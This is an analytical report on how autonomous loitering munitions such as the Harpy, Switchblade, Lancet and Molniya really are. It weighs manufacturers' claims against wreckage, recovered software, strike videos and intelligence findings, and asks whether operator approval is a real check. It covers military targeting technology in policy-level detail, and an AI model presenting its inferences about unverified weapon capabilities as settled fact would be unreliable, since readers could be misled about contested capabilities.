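The Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera, and can operate autonomously or with a human in control. IAI labels it "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop) on its product page. According to an aviation journalist quoted by Watts and Bode, the munition can target transmitters by itself with the radar seeker, but a person guides it when it uses the camera against targets that do not transmit. The radar seeker can also point the camera at a target so that the operator can inspect the target before approving an attack.

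IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) does not make that division. It advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", which, taken literally, would include targets that only the camera can detect. The wording may just be loose marketing, but if it is accurate, IAI now allows automatic engagement using the camera, which it used to allow only with the radar seeker.

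### The Switchblade: tracking after a person chooses

Steve Gitlin, then AeroVironment's chief marketing officer, explained the original Switchblade's controls in an interview with The War Zone, an American defence news site. The interview is undated but appears to be from around 2020, since he mentioned that year's Marine Corps budget as recent news.

The operator launches the Switchblade from its tube, sends it in the chosen direction and watches the live video. When the operator identifies a threat, they designate it on the screen. The munition steers itself from then on and follows the target if it moves. For a stationary target, the operator can designate satellite coordinates instead.

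The interviewer asked whether this made the Switchblade a hybrid, with a person in the loop and some autonomy at the end. Gitlin agreed and added that "the operator has to actually arm it". He also said that operators of AeroVironment's drones indicate what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the drone, rather than the operator flying it like a model aircraft.

Gitlin said that AeroVironment's products at the time had what some people would call basic autonomy. Asked about autonomous target recognition, he declined to give details but said the company was working on ways to reduce the mental load on operators and to keep working in "denied environments", which usually means places where an enemy jams radio or navigation signals. He said the company's road map called for "much higher levels of autonomy".

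Part of that road map seems to have reached the market in October 2025. The three Switchblades AeroVironment launched that month all use AV_Halo Vision, software that detects, classifies, locates and tracks people, vehicles and ships, even without satellite navigation or with poor communications. On the Switchblade 300 Block 20, the operator now taps a target on a touchscreen and can choose the angle of attack and the point of detonation.

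The Switchblade 600 Block 2 goes further, with more onboard processing and "advanced Automatic Target Recognition". AeroVironment does not explain in its announcement what happens after the software recognises something. If the software marks a vehicle on the operator's tablet and waits, it is aided target recognition, despite the company's term. If it can go on to attack, the operator no longer makes the decision that Gitlin described.

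The new models may keep a person involved, since they share a fire-control tablet and what AeroVironment calls "wave-off and recommit" features. An operator can presumably send the munition in again after aborting an attack. But an operator who can call off an attack has not necessarily approved it, so the wave-off feature fills only one of the blank cells in Block 2's column.

AeroVironment makes its boldest claim about the Switchblade 400, saying that the munition's recognition software and computing provide "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats". "Elimination" almost certainly means an attack. But the 400 has the same tablet and wave-off as the other Switchblades, so the phrase may describe what the weapon and its operator do together. AeroVironment does not make this claim for the 600, and it would be a mistake to assume it applies to that model.

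AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, told the trade magazine *Inside Unmanned Systems* in *Up Close* that "autonomy is a spectrum". Autonomy does vary by degree, but a single scale hides what a buyer would most want to know, because a weapon with excellent target recognition that always waits for human approval might rank the same as one with crude recognition that never waits.

### The Lancet: a claim that keeps changing

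The strongest Russian statements about the Lancet's autonomy came early. When the Kalashnikov Group announced in August 2021 that the Russian defence ministry had agreed technical requirements for the weapon, Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone* described the Lancet as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". The article also lists guidance by coordinates, camera or both, and a television channel that sends back pictures of the target.

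Watts and Bode found a similar phrase on ZALA's product page: "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". If someone has given the Lancet a specific target, "locating" may only mean finding again what a person or a scout drone has already found. If "given" only means a type of target, such as howitzers, the Lancet would choose which howitzer to strike.

In June 2022 a spokesperson for Rostec, a Russian state-owned arms conglomerate, called the Lancet-3 "highly autonomous" and said its optical system "helps independently ferret out and destroy a target". In November Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said the Lancet could "autonomously conduct reconnaissance and attack targets". By then Russian crews were using it in Ukraine with live video, which let an operator inspect a target before the strike. Watts and Bode therefore list both the claims of autonomous attack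 and the means of human control, without deciding between them.

In July 2023 Alexander Zakharov, ZALA's chief designer, was much more specific, but about the next generation of the Lancet. He said the operator would set the area and the munition would choose the target, according to www1.ru's *New generation of Russian Lancet drones will be virtually invulnerable, developers say* (2023). In his example, a drone told to attack "only armor" would spare pickup trucks and people. He said the drone would also have a table of prices, and if it detected a tank and a radar at once, it would attack the radar because radars cost more.

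This is the only statement in the series that clearly describes the Lancet selecting its own targets, and the only one that explains a rule by which it would choose. Zakharov said ZALA had already tested this behaviour and argued that electronic warfare could not stop such a munition because its computing is on board. An operator who sets the area and the class of target makes part of the decision, much as a Harpy crew does, but does not choose which vehicle to hit.

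ZALA's later descriptions of the Lancet are more modest. At the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, the company showed an export version that, according to Novichkov's *IDEX 2025*, has elements of artificial intelligence. These provide "automatic search and identification of priority targets", and the system can distinguish military from civilian objects. The phrase "priority targets" recalls Zakharov's price table, but searching for and identifying targets does not include selecting them. The cameras on the accompanying scout drone also help to guide the attack, which implies that a crew is watching.

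That August, ZALA's press service announced that targeting now happened in a "fully automatic mode". According to www1.ru (2025), this means that the operator selects an object and only then does the Lancet track it automatically, even if it is moving fast. Gitlin had described the same ability in the Switchblade about five years earlier. It was probably still a real improvement for the Lancet, since Watts and Bode thought in 2023 that its software suited mainly stationary objects.

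ZALA gave its clearest official description of IRRA, its guidance and target-recognition system, in June 2026. *Zala* (Balakirev, 2026) reports the company's statement to the news agency TASS that IRRA lets the Lancet operate autonomously under electronic warfare. ZALA said the munition can complete an attack without a person if the link breaks, which shortens reaction time and reduces the load on the crew. The Russian news site Lenta.ru worded the claim more narrowly, as the ability to finish an attack that has already begun.

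On the narrow reading, IRRA takes over only the tracking of a target that the operator has already selected. The claim about reaction time fits this reading less well, because there is little to react to once the attack is under way. ZALA may have meant that some of the earlier steps are automated too.

Accounts of how IRRA recognises a target are largely guesswork. In August 2026 the Telegram channel Voyennaya Khronika suggested, from footage of a strike, that the drone gathers several parameters of an object in turn and then classifies it as suitable for attack. Lenta.ru reported that the channel inferred this from the detection range and other indirect signs. This explanation is not in the table because it did not come from ZALA.

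ZALA representative Vadim Shevchuk went further at a Russian military exercise in October. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026), he says that an aircraft can find its position by comparing landmarks with a stored map, and use its camera to tell armour from light wheeled vehicles. He says it can then strike autonomously "if there is such a task from the operator". This is close to what Zakharov promised in 2023, with the operator turning on autonomous attack. However, Shevchuk was speaking of the company's drones in general and did not specifically say that the Lancet can do this.

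His main boast that day was a radio link with a range of more than 250 km. A company that expected its munitions to work alone would have less reason to invest in such a link, so ZALA seems to be pursuing both a link that is harder to break and software for when it breaks.

The most recent announcement, in November 2026, was of an onboard computing platform called Arsenal. According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), it fits every ZALA drone and can autonomously search for, classify and track objects in video and thermal images. It also calculates the speed, size, direction and distance of moving objects and displays them on a screen, which suggests that ZALA expects somebody to be watching. The company's description does not cover selecting or approving targets. Although Arsenal is compatible with the Lancet, Lancets at the front may not carry it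 yet.

### One word for different steps

IAI uses "autonomous" for everything the Harpy does from launch to impact. For the Harop, it uses the word mainly for operating the aircraft and assigns the attack to a person. Gitlin used it for a drone that keeps its position on an object somebody has chosen, while AeroVironment's newer publicity also applies it to detection and classification. ZALA and Rostec have used it, or "automatic", for reconnaissance, for tracking and for the last seconds after a link fails. ZALA also lists "autonomous drones" as a general capability on a website that includes unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, so the word may not refer to attacks.

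A weapon's use of artificial intelligence is an equally poor guide to how much its crew delegates to it. The Harpy is the oldest of the five designs and essentially just compares radio signals with a list, yet its crews delegate the most. Block 2 has far more sophisticated recognition but may still leave every decision to attack with its operator. Better software can let a weapon select targets of more kinds, but the maker and the army decide whether to allow it.

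Zakharov's plan for the Lancet would combine the two approaches. The operator would specify an area and a class of target, as a Harpy crew does, and the munition would choose the individual target. Recognition would be the hard part, because an active radar can be identified by its signal, while armor would have to be identified by its shape in a camera image, and the vehicle may be under a net, half hidden by trees or already burnt out.

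## How well does the evidence support the autonomy claims?

A manufacturer's description is weak evidence that a weapon works as advertised. Wreckage, strike footage, recovered software and independent tests can confirm or contradict parts of the description, but each has limits.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's description | What the company is willing to claim | Whether the weapon does it, and how reliably |
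| Parts found in wreckage | What the weapon could or could not do | What the software did with those parts |
| Strike footage | How one attack looked | Who chose the target; what happened in unreleased attacks |
| Recovered software | Which steps the weapon can take without approval | Which settings the crew used; how well the software works |
| Test by outsiders | How the weapon behaves in known conditions | Whether it behaves the same way in combat |

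A drone with neither an antenna nor a control cable cannot receive commands in flight. The absence of these parts can be stronger evidence of autonomy than a powerful computer, which the drone may or may not use to choose targets.

### The computer inside the Lancet

In March 2023 Ukrainian media published pictures of a dismantled Lancet that contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI software. Faragasso reviewed images of Lancet wreckage in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Faragasso writes in the key findings that the Jetson lets the Lancet "autonomously seek and track specific objects", but more cautiously calls the AI capabilities "purported" in the main text. According to the main text, designers can program such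 a module to identify possible targets and pass the information to an operator on the ground, which would be aided target recognition.

The module's presence cannot settle the question because the module runs whatever program its owner loads. The same computer could compare the ground with a stored map, follow a vehicle that an operator has marked, or pick out a vehicle by itself. Faragasso notes that another Russian company uses a Jetson in the Albatross M5, a reconnaissance drone that presumably does not use it to automate attacks.

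Three years later, Ukraine's military intelligence still described the Lancet as a weapon that an operator guides in real time. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions “Lancet” and “Scalpel”* (2026), the agency added that Russia was "attempting" to introduce elements of autonomous targeting with Jetson-based modules. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026) translates the same phrase as "autonomous guidance", which could mean only that the weapon follows a target a person has chosen. The claim about the Lancet's autonomy therefore depends partly on the translation.

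The agency published its findings to build support for sanctions, which gives it a reason to stress how advanced Russian weapons are and how many Western parts they contain. Its statement that an operator still guides the Lancet is more believable because it does not serve that purpose.

Some press accounts made stronger claims than Ukraine's military intelligence, which said that a Lancet shot down over Kyiv on 16 March "may indicate" an upgrade. NV's *Ukraine’s intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone* described the same aircraft as "heavily modified" and relayed another outlet's report that it carried artificial intelligence.

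### What the strike videos show

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes footage of a strike on a rocket launcher near Toretsk on 18 October, most likely in 2023. The operator keeps the launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border then appears around it with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact. Defence Blog took the video to show target tracking that still relied on an operator, which is more plausible than the claim by Russian Telegram channels that it showed autonomous target identification.

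A failed strike is in some ways better evidence of automation. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns aside at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. An operator steering by hand would have had little reason to aim at debris, so software was probably in control by then. But the video does not show who picked the vehicle.

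By March 2024 the display had changed again. SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that it now named vehicle types, such as the Leopard 2 tank, instead of showing a general lock-on message. This suggests that software was classifying objects in the camera image. But a munition can label a tank and still require an operator to decide whether to attack, and SOFX noted that scout drones still found the targets first. The labels in published videos also do not show how often the software is wrong, because the Russian side chooses which videos to release.

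How a munition flies can reveal more about its autonomy than its display does. ZALA credited Lancets with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian drone boats, which might suggest that software was steering. But Ukrainian technical specialists thought the manoeuvres in the footage looked more like those of a person steering during the final approach, according to CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

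CSIS also cites an interview in which a Lancet operator describes switching on a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack. CSIS identifies this as IRRA, a system ZALA also sells in civilian drones, where it marks things such as fires and damaged infrastructure for people to check. The interview is good evidence of automatic terminal guidance, but the operator turns it on after someone has chosen the target. In the attacks CSIS describes, a ground station crew selects the target from a scout drone's video and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet.

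### What has changed since June 2025?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision, among which it counted the Lancet, "cannot independently distinguish targets" and still relied on people to do so. But it also described a new Russian drone that reportedly selected its own targets and struck without an operator's authorisation. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, apparently still as tests.

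That drone closely matches the one CSIS calls the V2U. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have been involved. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, so the Institute's general caution about Russian drones is out of date.

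Newer evidence suggests that the Lancet has become better at recognising targets, but not that it works without an operator. In August 2026 footage reported by Lenta.ru, the display shows the software recognising and locking on to targets. The Lancet can probably now distinguish some types of vehicle, though the Institute doubted in 2025 that it could. Neither CSIS nor Ukrainian military intelligence describes it as deciding which vehicle to attack.

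### Two ways to finish an attack without a human

In Balakirev's version of ZALA's June 2026 statement, the Lancet can complete an attack without a person if the link breaks. This version leaves out the operator's role in confirming the target, which Lenta.ru included when it quoted more of the statement. According to ZALA, the system marks potential targets, the operator confirms one, and only then does the Lancet lock on and follow it by itself. If the link breaks, it can still finish the attack.

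ZALA says who approves the target. The longer version also explains the promised reduction in reaction time, since an operator doesn't have to search the whole picture for something the software has already marked.

"Finishes the attack without a human" could describe two different weapons unless the claim specifies whether an operator confirmed the target first. Suppose a Lancet is approaching two howitzers. In one case, the operator confirms the howitzer on the left, jamming cuts the link three seconds later, and the Lancet hits that howitzer. In the other, jamming cuts the link before the operator has confirmed anything, and the Lancet chooses a howitzer and hits it. Video from a scout drone overhead would look much the same in both cases.

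A timed recording of the operator's screen would show whether confirmation came before the link failed. Recovered software could show whether the munition can attack without confirmation. The most direct evidence would be a test in which observers withheld confirmation, cut the link and watched whether the munition attacked anyway. Successful strikes after confirmation, however many, would not show whether it can attack without it.

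### The Molniya: investigators open the computer

Ukrainian investigators came closer to that standard with the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. On 6 July 2026 one crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) relays the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team. They say people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks.

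The drones had cameras but no antennas, which is evidence that no operator was steering them. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), none of the roughly six drones flying together was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a newer Nvidia computer, with its contents unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The code is evidence of what the software was meant to do without an operator.

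Some of this still relies on what Ukrainian officials say. The Times photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Kramer does not report that anyone outside Ukraine examined the code. Meduza points out that the article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. That drone hit a wall, so its intended target is also inferred.

The word "selection" is also debatable, because people chose the petrol station and the software arguably chose only the point of impact. But a petrol station contains pumps, tanks, vehicles and people, and no person decided which of them the drone would attack.

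Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The missing antenna and the code are stronger evidence than the module, because Lancets guided by operators carried Nvidia modules years earlier.

The finding also does not apply to every Molniya. According to CSIS, the mass-produced versions have much simpler software that follows a moving object after an operator has locked on to it. Similarly, finding target-selection software in one Lancet would not show that the thousands of others had it.

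### The Harpy and the Harop

IAI's claim that the Harpy attacks without an operator fits its design, since the munition has no camera and cannot send anyone a picture of the target to approve. However, Bode and Watts (2023) say in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether systems such as the Harpy have ever been fielded in an autonomous mode.

Some analysts cited by Watts and Bode say the Harop attacks without human intervention, while IAI says an operator chooses the target. Both could be right if they are describing different modes, since StrategyPage reports a radar-homing mode in which the Harop could work much like a Harpy. But if every Harop has a camera instead of a radar seeker, as IAI's own source suggested, the analysts may have mistakenly applied a description of the Harpy to the Harop.

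For attacks using the camera, IAI's account is more convincing. The company knows the design, and it openly sells the Harpy as fully autonomous, so it doesn't generally hide autonomy. But the Harop can attack occupied vehicles, and admitting that it chose such targets itself would be more controversial than admitting that the Harpy chooses which radars to attack.

Wreckage from the Harops that Pakistan says it shot down might show whether those aircraft had radar seekers. Investigators would need the software or a test to determine whether the aircraft could attack without an operator's order.

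### The Switchblade

Most of what is known about the Switchblade's autonomy comes from AeroVironment. The company's modest claims about the original Switchblade 300 are easy to believe, because other weapons had long been able to follow a target that a person had chosen.

The claim that the Switchblade 600 Block 2 has automatic target recognition is more ambitious, and it comes from AeroVironment, which sells the weapon. The Lancet's recognition software has at least some outside evidence behind it, because Ukrainians have dismantled Lancets and analysts have studied videos of its successes and failures. A fair comparison must therefore hold AeroVironment's announcement to the same standard as ZALA's.

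The US Army may know much more about Block 2 than the public does, but the public cannot tell what it knows from its orders. A useful test report would give the rates at which the software identified targets correctly and marked civilian vehicles as targets, and show how both rates changed in bad weather or when targets were partly hidden. To settle the question of autonomy, it would also have to describe what the munition did when the operator approved nothing.

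### Who gains from exaggerating or playing down autonomy?

Armies want weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, so a maker can win sales by promising autonomy. The promise may also deter an enemy who relies on jamming. But the product may not match the promise. Kronshtadt, another Russian drone maker, had promoted AI-assisted drones and swarms since 2021, but CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined its downed Orion drones found no advanced onboard computers of the kind such AI usually needs. Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm that Russia had ever used the swarms.

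Makers can also present autonomy as a safety feature. Kramer reports that some experts argue future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can assess a target before striking is safer than an artillery shell, which cannot. ZALA's claim that its export system distinguishes military from civilian objects would appeal to buyers who accept that argument.

Law and public opinion give manufacturers reason to play down autonomy. Bode and Watts want a binding treaty that would include a ban on machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons with no human in the loop. AeroVironment has particular reason to emphasise the operator, because its main customer's policy distinguishes between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. ZALA probably faces less legal pressure in Russia, where, according to CSIS, a draft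 AI law published in March 2026 exempts defence.

A company's statement is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. ZALA gave up a more impressive claim when it said that an operator confirms the target, so that part of its June statement deserves some trust. AeroVironment's mention of a wave-off is weaker evidence because it reassures critics without hurting sales much. IAI's incentives are mixed because describing the Harpy as fully autonomous may attract some buyers but also invites calls for a ban.

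### When approval becomes a formality

Even an operator who approves every attack may have little real control. Bode and Watts argue that automation in loitering munitions has already reduced operators' control over particular attacks and their ability to judge the situation. When weapons use sensors to find targets over larger areas and longer periods, it is harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force, and human control may become "more nominal than meaningful".

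This could happen with a system like IRRA. An operator looks at a shaky picture for a few seconds and sees a vehicle that the software has marked as a tank. If the software has usually been right, the operator may approve almost everything it marks. ZALA promotes shorter reaction times and a lighter workload as advantages, but a crew that reacts faster has less time to notice a mistake.

The argument against calling these weapons autonomous is that the operator still has real power over a strike. Bode and Watts report that, according to manufacturers, operators must authorise strikes, can watch the munition through a two-way link and can call off an attack if conditions change. They accept that such weapons do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor triggers the use of force. The Switchblade also has a separate arming step, so accidentally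 marking a target is not enough to start an attack.

A wave-off helps if a civilian walks into view, but only while the operator still has a link to the weapon. ZALA says the Lancet can finish an attack alone after losing that link. An arming step makes the operator act deliberately, but it doesn't help the operator tell whether the marked vehicle is really a tank.

Bode and Watts concede that gaps in public information limit what they can say about the quality of human control, and they ask states to publish more, including how they train operators. Researchers could also show trained operators a mix of correct and incorrect target suggestions, under realistic time pressure, and count how many incorrect ones the operators reject. Operators' approval would be a real check if they rejected most of these, but if they approved incorrect suggestions about as often as correct ones, the software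 would in effect be selecting the targets.
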